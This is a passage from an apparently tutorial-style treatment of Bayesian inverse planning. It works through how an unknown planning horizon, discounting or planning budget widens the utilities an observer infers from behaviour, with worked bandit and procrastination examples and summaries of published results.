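For the other parameters, Evans and colleagues use independent uniform priors over bounded ranges. Independence is convenient but doubtful for a horizon, since people may well think further ahead about things they care about more. An observer who believes this can let the prior over C depend on how much is at stake. With few observations, the choice of prior can matter a good deal, so it is worth trying more than one.

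### One horizon per person or a new one at each step

The tuple contains a single C, which assumes that the agent looks equally far ahead every time it chooses. The alternative is that the agent draws a new horizon at each step from some distribution. The two assumptions put the sum over C in different places:

Fixed: P(actions) = Σ P(C) ∏ P(aᵢ | C)

Redrawn: P(actions) = ∏ Σ P(C) P(aᵢ | C)

In the corridor from the previous section, a person with horizon C = 3 almost always goes left to the reward of 5, and a person with C = 6 usually goes right to the reward of 8. Suppose someone walks the corridor four times, and the observer considers the two horizons equally likely beforehand. The probability that she goes left every time is 0.49 if her horizon stays fixed across the walks and 0.07 if it is redrawn before each one. For a particular sequence of two lefts and two rights, the probabilities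 are 0.001 and 0.06, respectively.

The choice also affects the inferred utilities. An observer who assumes a fixed horizon can still explain the mixed record by supposing that she looks six steps ahead and values the two rewards equally. That explanation also gives the record a probability of 0.06. The observer can therefore mistake a change in her horizon between walks for indifference between the rewards.

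A fixed horizon makes sense when it describes a stable habit and the observations come from similar situations. A horizon redrawn for each choice suits people whose attention varies, but it leaves out any continuity between choices. The driving and road-crossing results of Kim and colleagues support an intermediate option, in which the horizon depends on the situation.

An observer modeling several people must also decide which parameters they share. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) assumes one reward function for everybody and a separate distribution of planning budgets for each person or group. Sharing a reward function is reasonable for chess players, who nearly all want to win, but would be risky for diners. If one group prefers familiar food, a model with shared utilities can explain the difference only through planning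 or noise, so the observer may wrongly infer that the group is short-sighted. Separate utilities for each group avoid this mistake but leave less data for each estimate. A compromise is to let each group's utilities vary around a common average.

### Enumerating every combination

The most direct way to compute the posterior is by enumeration, as in the diner's table. The observer lists the possible values of each parameter, solves the planning problem for every combination, multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, and normalises. Evans and colleagues did this with a discrete grid for the continuous parameters. The result is exact for the grid, but the grid only approximates the continuous parameters.

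In one of their examples, an agent chooses a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Their model still gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because it averages over both agents that give in to temptation and agents that simply like donuts. In a model without agents that give in to temptation, the choices imply a preference for donuts, and the café visit counts as noise.

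A grid can also be used to predict what the agent will do next. For a person who puts off a task, *Modeling Agents* uses a grid of eight possible rewards, five noise levels and five discount rates, or 200 combinations. With two days left and the work not done, the model gives a probability of about 0.2 that the person will do it at the last minute. The version without discounting has 40 combinations and gives a probability of 0.005.

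The cost is the number of combinations times the cost of planning for each. Adding six possible horizons to the 200 combinations makes 1,200, and every further unknown utility with eight values multiplies the total by eight. Beliefs are worse, because a belief is a whole distribution. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* builds its grid of beliefs by dividing k equal portions of probability among n possible states. The number of ways to do this is

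(n + k − 1)! / (k! × (n − 1)!)

If a key might be in any of three boxes, dividing the probability into four equal portions gives 15 possible beliefs. Ten boxes and ten portions give 92,378.

Planning takes less computation when a program can store results and reuse them. An agent with ten steps to go on the number line from the first section faces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of moves, but these pass through only 100 different combinations of position and time. An agent that is still learning has to plan from every belief it might come to hold, and different sequences lead to the same belief far less often, so the program can reuse fewer results.

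The replayed beliefs depend on b₀ and the observations but not on the utilities, noise or horizon, so the observer can compute them once for each b₀. The expected utilities change with α, because a softmax agent takes its own future mistakes into account. Short horizons usually take little computation to evaluate. Most of the computation goes to the full-length planner, the one hypothesis the observer shouldn't leave out.

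### Following the agent with particles

Enumeration is impractical for the search-budget planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues because its random budgets and searches allow far too many plans to list. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, instead uses sequential Monte Carlo, which represents the posterior with a limited number of weighted guesses, called particles, and updates them as each observation arrives.

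Each particle has a goal, drawn from the prior, and a plan for reaching it. When the agent moves, the algorithm checks whether each particle's plan covers that moment. If it doesn't, the algorithm draws a search budget, runs the planner from the particle's current state and adds the resulting partial plan. It then multiplies every particle's weight by the probability of the new observation, so particles whose plans lead elsewhere lose weight. The total weight on a goal approximates its posterior probability.

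This saves a lot of computation because the observer never has to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance. However, a few particles can end up with nearly all the weight. The algorithm then resamples, copying heavy particles and dropping light ones, and can "rejuvenate" the survivors by proposing changes to them. One change replaces a particle's goal with another that is close to where the agent is now. Another replans from about the point where the particle's plan diverged from the observed path. Rejuvenation lets the algorithm return to a goal it had dropped too early.

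Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a full softmax policy for each goal. The table gives the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's path, and the average computing time per step.

| Domain | Possible goals | Plan search: correct | Baseline: correct | Plan search: seconds | Baseline: seconds |
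|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

The baseline's 33% and 5% are no better than guessing because it had not finished computing its policies in those domains. These results show that full planning was impractical, not that it was a bad model of the agent. When the researchers gave the baseline the observed paths in advance so that it could focus on the relevant states, it beat plan search at this stage in all four domains.

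A pilot study provides better evidence for the planner itself. Eight people judged an agent's goal along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The algorithm's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgments, compared with 0.51 for the baseline with advance knowledge. The algorithm also did fairly well on paths from five human players, ranking the true goal first 79% of the time with the doors and keys and 73% with the block words.

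These results all concern goals. The observer fixed r = 2 and q = 0.95, the two numbers that control the agent's persistence, and the algorithm drew budgets from the distribution they define without reporting a posterior over them. The fixed values matter somewhat. When the researchers generated paths from a less persistent agent, with q = 0.8, accuracy on the doors and keys fell from 73% to 53%, partly because such an agent behaves more randomly.

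To infer persistence as well, the observer could give each particle its own r and q. Resampling would soon leave only a few of the original values, so the algorithm would need a rejuvenation step that proposes new ones. It would probably also need many more particles than the ten per goal that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used.

### Scoring every budget for the price of the largest

Jacob and colleagues infer the budget directly. In their latent inference budget model, agent i draws a budget β at each step from its own distribution, p(β | ηᵢ), and then chooses with a planning procedure that stops when the budget runs out. The observer looks for the rewards R and the budget parameters η that maximise

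Σ log Σ p(β | ηᵢ) × P(a | s, R, β)

The outer sum is over all observed actions and the inner sum is over all possible budgets. Jacob and colleagues compute the inner sum without running the planner separately for each budget by using anytime algorithms, which can be stopped at any point and still give an answer.

An anytime algorithm improves its answer in steps, each starting from the result of the one before. A single run of 100 steps therefore produces the results for every budget from 1 to 100, whereas running each budget separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps. The observer only has to record, after each step, the probability that the algorithm would choose each action if it stopped there.

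The reward-myopic planner has the same property, as long as the utilities and transition rules don't change with time. To value actions over ten steps, a program first has to value them over one step, two steps and so on up to nine, so it already has the values for the shorter horizons. Adding C to the unknowns then takes little more computation than planning with the longest horizon alone.

The trick doesn't help with the utilities, because changing U changes every value in the calculation and the observer has to run the planner again for each set of utilities. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) gives the computation needed for exact goal inference as proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of goals, B the largest computational budget and T the number of steps. If the agent plans from scratch at each step with an anytime algorithm, an unknown budget adds almost no computation,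 but each additional goal adds an amount proportional to B × T.

### What the budget model recovered

The first test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents were search-and-estimate planners that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and estimated the rest from the exits' rewards and distances. Jacob and colleagues then tried to recover the rewards and search depths from the agents' paths. They compared their model with models that fixed the search depth and with a noise-only model, in which every agent plans all the way to an exit but chooses with some degree of randomness.

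| Model | Next action predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Depth fixed at 0 | 5% |
| Depth fixed at 20 | 16% |
| Full planning with inferred noise | 20% |
| Inferred budget | 44% |

The budget model recovered the five depths almost perfectly. The noise-only model's inferred noise levels didn't differ significantly between the agents, although one looked one step ahead and another looked twenty. This supports the idea that a short horizon leaves a pattern that noise can't reproduce.

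But this test was easier than inference about real people, because the researchers fitted the same model that generated the data, including the exact form of the agents' estimates. The alternatives were also easy to beat, since guessing among four directions would be right about 25% of the time. Even with nearly perfect estimates of depth, the model mispredicted more than half of the actions. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors entirely to mistakes in the inferred rewards. Some must come from the simulated agents' softmax choices, which are random and can't be predicted perfectly. But if the explanation is even partly right, the model inferred the agents' planning depths accurately but not their rewards.

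The researchers also applied the model to 46,994 rounds of a language game between human players. A speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. According to the inferred budgets, the weakest players use words literally and stronger ones sometimes consider the listener. This is plausible, but inferring the budget hardly improved predictions. With players grouped by skill, accuracy was 84.0%, against 83.9% for a model that inferred noise. With games grouped by difficulty, the budget model was less accurate than the noise model, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

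For chess, the budget was the number of positions examined in Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play one position at a time. Jacob and colleagues fitted budgets to groups of human players in a dataset of about 75,000 moves. With players grouped by rating, the model predicted 44.17% of moves. The rival model, which instead inferred how strongly the search favours the moves people usually play, predicted 43.77%. Using a fixed budget of 100 positions gave 43.64%, and imitating human moves without search gave 42.06%. Most of the improvement over imitation therefore came from including search, and inferring the budget added about half a percentage point.

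The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. This is the order one would expect, which is encouraging because the model had no information about what these groupings meant. This pattern doesn't prove that the players searched more positions. Stronger players may instead recognise good moves more quickly, and the model can reproduce better play with a larger budget.

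None of these experiments measured how uncertain the utilities are when the budget is unknown. The fitting procedure returns only the best set of rewards, and many other sets might have fitted almost as well with different budgets. In chess, the researchers trained a function on about six million moves to estimate the value of each position, then kept it fixed while they inferred the budgets, so no trade-off between budget and utility could show up. The likelihood could still be used to compute a joint posterior. The observer would have to combine it with a prior over utilities and keep the whole distribution, on a grid or as samples, instead of only its highest point.

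### Newer ways to propose and score hypotheses

Much later work has extended inverse planning to richer goals and more realistic scenes. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers what someone is trying to do from one to three demonstrations of a household task. Its hypotheses are short programs that specify goals, subgoals and constraints. A vision-language model proposes the programs, a robot planner scores how sensible the demonstration is under each one, and the scores guide the next round of proposals. Compared with systems that used a vision-language model without this scoring, the method raised the robot's success rate by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. This could help an observer who can't list all the possible utilities in advance. However, the planner's computing budget is an input, so the method as described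 doesn't infer how far ahead the demonstrator was thinking.

Language models can also replace the planner. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers goals and beliefs with the usual Bayesian formula but gets the probability of each action from a language model. This avoids the computation that planning requires, but the calculation does not include C. Any assumption about how far ahead people plan is implicit in the language model's probabilities, so the observer can't vary it to see whether a shorter horizon would explain the actions better. *AutoToM* (2025) keeps an explicit model and automatically chooses which mental variables to include, adjusting the set as it goes. It could in principle add a horizon when goals and beliefs explain an action badly, if a horizon is among its candidate variables.

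The closest successor to the budget model is *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), which infers the parameters of resource-bounded planning from sequences of actions, whereas most earlier work inferred goals, beliefs or preferences. It uses amortised inference, which typically involves simulating many agents with known parameters and training a neural network to map behaviour to a posterior. The trained network can then analyse a new person's behaviour quickly. A researcher who wanted to infer utilities as well as horizons could train a network on agents that differ in both, but would need enough simulations to cover the combinations.

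## How much the inferred utilities widen: one choice worked through

An observer who doesn't know an agent's horizon will usually be less certain about the agent's utilities. We can calculate how much less certain by hand, using a small example from *Modeling Agents*. An agent has ten turns. On each turn she can pick a known option, which always gives chocolate, or an unknown one, which gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. Champagne is worth 20 to her and getting nothing is worth 0. She thinks the chance that the unknown option gives champagne is 0.3, and she would know after trying it once.

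On her first turn she picks the chocolate. The observer knows all of this and wants to infer c, the utility of chocolate. Before seeing her choice, he considers 21 values of c equally likely: every whole number from 0 to 19, and 25. This prior has a mean of 10.2 and a standard deviation of 6.5.

The book compares two observers. One assumes that the agent plans for every remaining turn, and the other allows that she may be reward-myopic, using the book's prior over the horizon C from the previous section. Both assume α = 1000, which leaves practically no noise. The book gives its results only as graphs, so the numbers below come from working the example by hand.

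### When the unknown option is worth trying

Let p be the agent's probability of champagne and V its utility, and suppose she looks C turns ahead. If the unknown option turns out to be champagne, she gains V − c on this turn and on every later turn she is considering. If it turns out to be nothing, she loses c once and goes back to chocolate. She should therefore try it when

p × C × (V − c) > (1 − p) × c

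Solving for c gives the exploration threshold:

c < pVC / (1 + p(C − 1))

With C = 1 the threshold is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so she tries the unknown option only if chocolate is worth less than 6 to her. With C = 2 the threshold is 12/1.3 = 9.2, and with C = 10 it is 60/3.7 = 16.2. It rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 20, since nobody would give up chocolate worth more than 20 to look for champagne worth 20. A value of 25 for chocolate is therefore compatible with her choice at every horizon.

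She also has no reason to take the chocolate now and try the other option later. She loses p × (V − c) on average for each turn she delays, which is positive whenever c is below 20. So if she picks chocolate on the first turn, she isn't planning to explore at all.

The threshold is a simple case of the finite-horizon Gittins index. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) describes this index as the price per round that a rational learner should be willing to pay to play an option, given that she can stop whenever she likes. Here she would stop after one round if she found nothing and keep playing if she found champagne. Putting that rule into the definition gives the formula above. The index depends only on how many rounds remain and what the agent currently believes about the option, as *On Bayesian index policies for sequential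 resource allocation* (2016) also explains.

This shortcut works because she already knows what the chocolate gives her. Lattimore shows that when both options are uncertain and the number of rounds is finite, picking the option with the higher index is not always optimal. An observer of a fully rational agent would then have to solve the whole planning problem.

### What one choice of chocolate reveals

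For each horizon, the observer discards the values of c below the threshold. When C = 1 and c = 6, the two options are equally good, so she picks chocolate half the time and the observer gives the value 6 half weight.

| Horizon C | Threshold | Values of c that remain | Mean of c | Standard deviation of c | Prior probability of C | Posterior probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 to 19, 25, and half of 6 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
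| 2 | 9.2 | 10 to 19, 25 | 15.5 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 12 to 19, 25 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 13 to 19, 25 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 15 to 19, 25 | 18.3 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 17 to 19, 25 | 19.75 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unknown | | | 15.0 | 4.7 | | |

The last column is each prior probability multiplied by the number of values that remain. For C = 1 this is 0.4 × 14.5 = 5.8, and for C = 10 it is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The six products add up to 10.7, so the posterior probability of C = 1 is 5.8/10.7 = 0.54. Short horizons gain probability because a short-sighted agent would pick chocolate under more of the possible utilities.

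The observer who fixes the horizon at ten estimates that chocolate is worth 19.75, with a standard deviation of 3.1. When the observer doesn't know the horizon, the estimate drops to 15.0 and the standard deviation rises by about half, to 4.7.

This comparison understates the difference, because the isolated value of 25 inflates both standard deviations. It accounts for most of the spread at a fixed horizon of ten. If the observer had ruled out 25 from the start, only 17, 18 and 19 would remain at that horizon, with a standard deviation of 0.8. With the horizon unknown, the standard deviation would be 3.7, more than four times as large. The ratio between the two observers' standard deviations therefore depends as much on the prior over utilities as on the horizon.

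Changing the number of turns shows the pattern that the book describes in its graphs:

| Task length | Mean of c, full planning assumed | Mean of c, horizon unknown | Mean of C, horizon unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 19.75 | 15.0 | 2.2 |

In a longer task, an agent who plans to the end has more to gain from exploring. If she still refuses to explore, the first observer has to conclude that she likes chocolate even more. The second observer can conclude that she is probably short-sighted, so his estimate of c hardly changes. In a two-turn task the observers nearly agree, and the assumption about the horizon does little harm.

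### Where the extra uncertainty comes from

The obvious explanation for the wider posterior is that the observer doesn't know which horizon is right, and different horizons imply different utilities. That turns out to be a small part of it. The law of total variance splits the variance of c, the square of its standard deviation, into two parts:

Var(c) = E[Var(c | C)] + Var(E[c | C])

The first part is the average variance that would remain if the observer knew the horizon. The second is the variance of the means across horizons. With the posterior probabilities from the table as weights, the first part is 19.4 and the second is 3.1, for a total of 22.5.

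So if the observer learned the agent's exact horizon, the variance would fall by only 14% on average, and the standard deviation would fall from 4.7 to about 4.4. The reduction is small because three quarters of the posterior probability is on horizons of one and two turns, whose means are less than two apart, even though the means in the table range from 13.6 to 19.75. Most of the widening happens because a short-sighted agent's choice of chocolate is weak evidence of how much she likes it, and the observer who assumed a horizon of ten had treated it as strong evidence.

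Making the horizon unknown can also narrow the posterior. An observer who fixes C = 1 gets a standard deviation of 4.9, while one who leaves the horizon open gets 4.7, because the open model gives some probability to longer horizons, under which the choice rules out more values of c. The open model's variance is at least the average of the variances for the separate horizons, but it can be lower than the largest of them.

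A narrow posterior can also be wrong. Suppose the agent really looks one turn ahead and values chocolate at 8. The observer who assumes a horizon of ten has given that value zero probability. His posterior mean is almost four posterior standard deviations from the true value, and he cannot tell this from his result. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two problems: several reward functions may fit the same behaviour, and a wrong model of the agent may lead to a false conclusion about its reward. Fixing the horizon reduces the first problem but risks causing the second.

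Yao and colleagues found something similar with discount factors. They prove that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, the reward functions that reproduce the behaviour may not include the true one. They also ran a small test with two experts who shared a reward function. For every pair of discount factors they tried, exactly one reward function fitted the behaviour, up to a constant, but about 40% of these reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks. An observer who had picked one pair in advance could easily have inferred the wrong reward function despite a perfect fit and a unique solution.

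### Watching her refuse nine more times

More observations may not reduce this uncertainty much. If the agent goes on to pick chocolate on all ten turns, the mean of c rises from 15.0 to 15.2 and the standard deviation falls from 4.7 to 4.6. The probability that she looks only one turn ahead falls from 0.54 to 0.53.

Even these tiny changes come from a single case, the tie at C = 1 and c = 6, where ten chocolates in a row would be very unlikely. Under every other combination still possible after the first turn, the agent was certain to keep choosing chocolate. Choosing chocolate teaches her nothing about the unknown option, and she has less to gain from trying it as the turns run out. A ten-turn planner's threshold starts at 16.2, then falls to 13.6 with five turns left and to 6 on the last. Lattimore cites a general result of this kind from Bradt and colleagues, who proved in 1956 that with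 one known and one unknown option, the optimal strategy never returns to the unknown option after switching to the known one.

Noise changes this somewhat. With α = 1, a one-turn planner who values chocolate at 7 would pick it 73% of the time, so the probability of ten in a row would be only 4%. Repeated refusals would then be evidence against values just above the threshold, but would still do little to rule out values well above it. If she valued chocolate at 12, the probability of ten in a row would be 98%.

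The diner in the first section ordered her usual dish ten times. If she chooses with little noise, her friend learns almost nothing from the last nine orders that he didn't learn from the first, and he would learn almost nothing more from an eleventh.

### When her belief is unknown as well

So far the observer has known that the agent puts the chance of champagne at 0.3. In practice he would rarely know this, and her belief can stand in for her horizon almost perfectly. Dividing the condition for exploring by (1 − p) × (V − c) gives

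C × p / (1 − p) > c / (V − c)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds she gives to champagne. Her threshold depends on her horizon and these odds only through their product, so an agent who looks twice as far ahead but gives champagne half the odds has the same threshold.

Take a threshold of 12. The right-hand side is then 12/8 = 1.5, and solving for p gives the trade-off curve

p = 3 / (2C + 3)

| Horizon C | Belief p that gives a threshold of 12 |
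|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.13 |

A hopeful agent who thinks only about the present turn and a pessimistic one who thinks about all ten therefore make the same first choice. Ignoring noise and exact ties, they also behave identically for the rest of the task, whatever chocolate is worth to them. If chocolate is worth less than 12, both try the unknown option at once and then stick with whichever option is better, and if it is worth more than 12, neither ever tries the unknown option. An observer can't tell the two agents apart by watching all ten turns, but could by giving them a task of a different length.

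To see what this does to the inferred utility, suppose the observer considers beliefs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 equally likely. After one choice of chocolate, his posterior for c is:

| | Belief known to be 0.3 | Belief unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fixed at 10 | mean 19.75, standard deviation 3.1 | mean 17.7, standard deviation 4.3 |
| Horizon unknown | mean 15.0, standard deviation 4.7 | mean 14.2, standard deviation 5.3 |

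Leaving the belief open widens the posterior a good deal when the horizon is fixed, but much less when the horizon is already unknown. Short-sightedness and pessimism can both explain her choice, so once the observer accepts that she may be short-sighted, he has less need to assume she is pessimistic.

The table also shows that an observer who assumes the wrong horizon can't correct for it just by treating her beliefs as unknown. If she is actually short-sighted, the observer in the top right-hand cell will tend to infer that she is pessimistic. His estimate of c improves, but for the wrong reason, and he may then waste time trying to persuade her that champagne is likelier than she thinks.

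### What a friend should advise

Evans and colleagues motivate preference inference with practical questions, such as which posts or jobs to show somebody. The equivalent question here is whether a friend should tell the agent to try the unknown option. Suppose the friend can speak to her before the first turn of another ten-turn game, with a new unknown option. He has seen her pick chocolate once, agrees that the chance of champagne is 0.3, and cares about her total utility over all ten turns.

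Trying the option is worthwhile for her if c is 16 or less. The observer who fixed the horizon at ten assumed that she had already made this calculation correctly, so he necessarily ruled out all of those values and puts the probability that trying it is worthwhile at 0. The observer who left the horizon open puts it at 0.63, his posterior probability that c is in that range.

The size of the gain matters too. If c is below 20, trying the unknown option first changes her expected total by 60 − 3.7c. At c = 7 she gains 34.1, at c = 16 she gains only 0.8, and at c = 19 she loses 10.3. If c is 25 she loses 19, since she would go back to chocolate whatever she found. Averaged over the posterior, the change is −9.7 for the observer who assumes a fixed horizon and +5.8 for the one who treats the horizon as unknown, so they would give her opposite advice after seeing the same choice.

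The second observer shouldn't be too confident, however, because after a single observation the advice can depend on the prior over the horizon. His prior gave full-length planning a probability of only 0.1. With the safer prior from the previous section, which puts one half on a horizon of ten and spreads the rest evenly over horizons of one to nine, the chance that trying the option would serve her would be 0.33, and the average change would be −3.1. He would then tell her to stay with the chocolate.

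Even with the original prior, a cautious friend might not recommend the unknown option. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a learner can reach a goal by crossing a tile with an unknown reward or by walking around it. The expert's behaviour is consistent with either route being best. Using the posterior mean reward, the learner values crossing at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it crosses. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean reward lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the learner goes around. In the chocolate example, the gain averages 5.8, with a standard deviation of about 15 due to uncertainty about c. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves about −24, so a friend who followed the same rule would not recommend the unknown option.

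A well-placed hint would be better than telling her what to choose. Jacob and colleagues suggest that an observer who knew an agent's planning budget could help it this way. The friend could point out that if she finds champagne, she can have it on all the remaining turns. If she is short-sighted and values chocolate at 16 or less, she will now try the other option. If she values it at 17 or more, she will stay with chocolate and lose nothing.

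If the hint gets her to consider all ten turns, it raises her expected total by an average of 9.5 under the book's prior and 3.4 under the safer one. It beats both telling her to explore and saying nothing, and the friend doesn't need to know how much she likes chocolate.

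## Behaviour that a short horizon and a different preference explain equally well

The agent who never tries the unknown option may be short-sighted, or she may simply love chocolate. An observer faces the same doubt when people take a small reward now over a larger one later, leave work until the deadline, give in to temptation, or walk past things they would have enjoyed. A strict cutoff, which gives no weight to anything beyond C steps, fits some of these behaviours much better than others, even though a short horizon seems a natural explanation for all of them.

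### Taking a near reward over a distant one

An agent can take a reward worth 5 at once or set off for another that arrives four steps later. She takes the near one. An observer wants to infer R, the value of the distant reward to her. His prior for R is uniform over the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and he gives even odds that her horizon reaches the distant reward. Her choices have almost no noise.

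If her horizon falls short, she takes the near reward whatever R is. Her choice then carries no information about R, and the posterior for R equals the prior, provided the observer's prior treats R and the horizon as independent. If her horizon reaches the distant reward, she takes the near one when R is below 5, half the time when R is exactly 5, and never when R is higher. The probability of the near choice is then 5.5/11 = 0.5, against 1 for a short horizon. Seeing it raises the probability of a short horizon from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability that R exceeds 5 is

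2/3 × 5/11 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.30

| What the observer assumes | Probability that R exceeds 5 | Mean of R |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing her choice | 0.45 | 5 |
| Horizon surely reaches the distant reward | 0 | 2.3 |
| Horizon surely falls short | 0.45 | 5 |
| Even odds | 0.30 | 4.1 |

An observer who is sure that the agent looked far enough ahead to see the distant reward concludes that she can't prefer it. An observer who gives even odds that she looked that far still puts the probability that she prefers it at 0.30. Watching her make the same choice ten times raises this only to 0.31, because the repetition rules out a tie at R = 5, which slightly favours a short horizon.

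Only the choice of the near reward is ambiguous. If she had gone for the distant reward, he would have known that her horizon reached it and that it was worth at least 5 to her. He therefore learns least about the distant preferences of people who keep taking near rewards.

A discount factor creates a different ambiguity. She now compares 5 with γ⁴R, so every pair with the same γ⁴R predicts the same choices. Suppose α = 1 and she takes the near reward 73% of the time. The softmax formula then puts γ⁴R at 4, and these pairs all lie on the trade-off curve:

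| Discount factor γ | Value of the distant reward R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.85 | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 9.8 |

A million more choices of this kind would let the observer estimate γ⁴R very precisely, but they wouldn't help him separate γ from R. If he knew γ, he could infer R from her choices. But if she plans only up to a cutoff C that falls short of the reward, he can learn nothing about R from them, even if he knows C exactly.

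Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that an observer may be unable to work out what a short-sighted agent should do if she planned to the end, even if he knows the weight she gives to rewards at each delay and has unlimited data from a task that is certain to end. In their framework, a cutoff is a set of weights that drops from 1 to 0. Two reward functions can produce the same behaviour under a cutoff but recommend different actions to a far-sighted planner. For an agent who looks only one step ahead, this happens in nearly every environment. For longer cutoffs, their theorems guarantee only that it happens in some environments, so how much this matters depends on the task.

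Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer who watches agents pursue the same reward under two different discount factors can recover the reward up to a constant. But the observer has to know both discount factors, and Yao and colleagues object that in most applications nobody does.

### Leaving work until the deadline

In the procrastination problem from *Modeling Agents*, a person has ten days to do an unpleasant task. The work has a utility of −1 and brings a reward, R, the next day. Each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. She waits for eight days and does the work on the ninth, her last chance.

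A person who plans for all ten days and makes few mistakes would never do this. She should start on the first day if the reward is worth more than the work, since waiting only makes her worse off, and never start if it is worth less.

A hyperbolic discounter might well keep putting off the work. She divides a utility d days away by 1 + kd, so the work looks much less unpleasant tomorrow than today. With R = 4 and k = 2, working now is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 to her on the first day, and working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so she decides to work tomorrow. She is Naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee her own changes of mind, and the next day she makes the same comparison again.

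| Day | Value of working today | Value of working tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.07 | no longer possible |

On day nine the alternative is to get nothing, so she finally works.

Here too, different combinations of the reward R and the discount rate k can produce the same behaviour. Without noise, she works only on the last day if R is between 3.8 and 4.85 when k = 2, between 4.8 and 6.9 when k = 3, and between 5.8 and 8.9 when k = 4. Below these ranges she never does the work, and above them she does it immediately. A discount rate of 1 or less can't produce the pattern. The observer can infer that she cares about the task, but the more steeply she discounts, the more she must care to behave this way.

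With two days left, the book's optimal-planning observer assigns last-minute work a probability of 0.005, while the observer that allows for discounting assigns it about 0.2. Counting the possible combinations of reward and discount rate roughly reproduces these figures. The book's observers consider eight possible rewards, from 0.5 to 8. Without noise or discounting, only the reward of 0.5 explains the waiting, and a person with that reward never works. With five possible discount rates there are 40 combinations, and 16 of them predict eight days of waiting. Four of these 16 predict work on the ninth day, which gives a probability of 0.25, close to the book's 0.2. In the other 12, the reward is too small, given the discount rate, for the person to work even on the last day.

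When she does work, the optimal-planning observer has to raise his estimate of the reward and attribute her delay to heavy noise, as the standard model did with Alice's tedious task. The observer who allowed for discounting also raises his estimate of the reward, from about 3 to about 6 in the noiseless count, but barely changes his estimate of her noise.

In this problem, a strict cutoff on the planning horizon can't explain last-minute work, though such work can look like a sign of a short horizon. With C = 1, the planner sees the cost of working but never the reward, so she doesn't work even on day nine. With C = 2 or more, she sees both as soon as the task begins, and works on day one if the reward is worth the effort. An exponential discounter doesn't wait either, because if she finds the task worthwhile after discounting, she would rather finish it today than tomorrow. Without noise,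 only the hyperbolic discounter among these planners waits and then works.

This depends on the reward coming right after the work. Suppose instead that payment arrives on day ten however early she finishes. A person with C = 2 first sees the payment on day nine and works then, while one with C = 4 sees it on day seven. An exponential discounter also waits until the last moment if waiting carries no penalty, because she discounts later effort more heavily while the value of the payment stays the same. An observer therefore needs to know when the reward arrives before inferring anything from a late start.

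Even with an immediate reward, a patient person may be putting off the work because it is easier on some days than others and she is waiting for a good day. The book's example leaves out this explanation, and Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that it is very hard to rule out. In their model, the agent draws a new payoff for doing the task each day from the same distribution, which the observer can't see. She may also be present-biased, multiplying everything after today by an extra factor β.

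In one example, two drivers each have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, and the other has β = 0.8 and knows it. With suitably different distributions of daily costs, their chances of paying on any given day, if they haven't paid already, differ by less than half a percentage point. Both have just over a 73% chance of paying on the last day.

More generally, as long as the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, any degree of present bias can explain the data under some distribution of payoffs, whether the agent is fully aware or completely unaware of her bias. Assuming a convenient distribution produces an estimate, but it may be very wrong. In another example, the agent has no present bias (β = 1), and the observer knows her exact daily chances of finishing and the mean and variance of her payoffs. Fitting four standard but incorrect distributions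 gives him estimates of β between 0.56 and 0.82.

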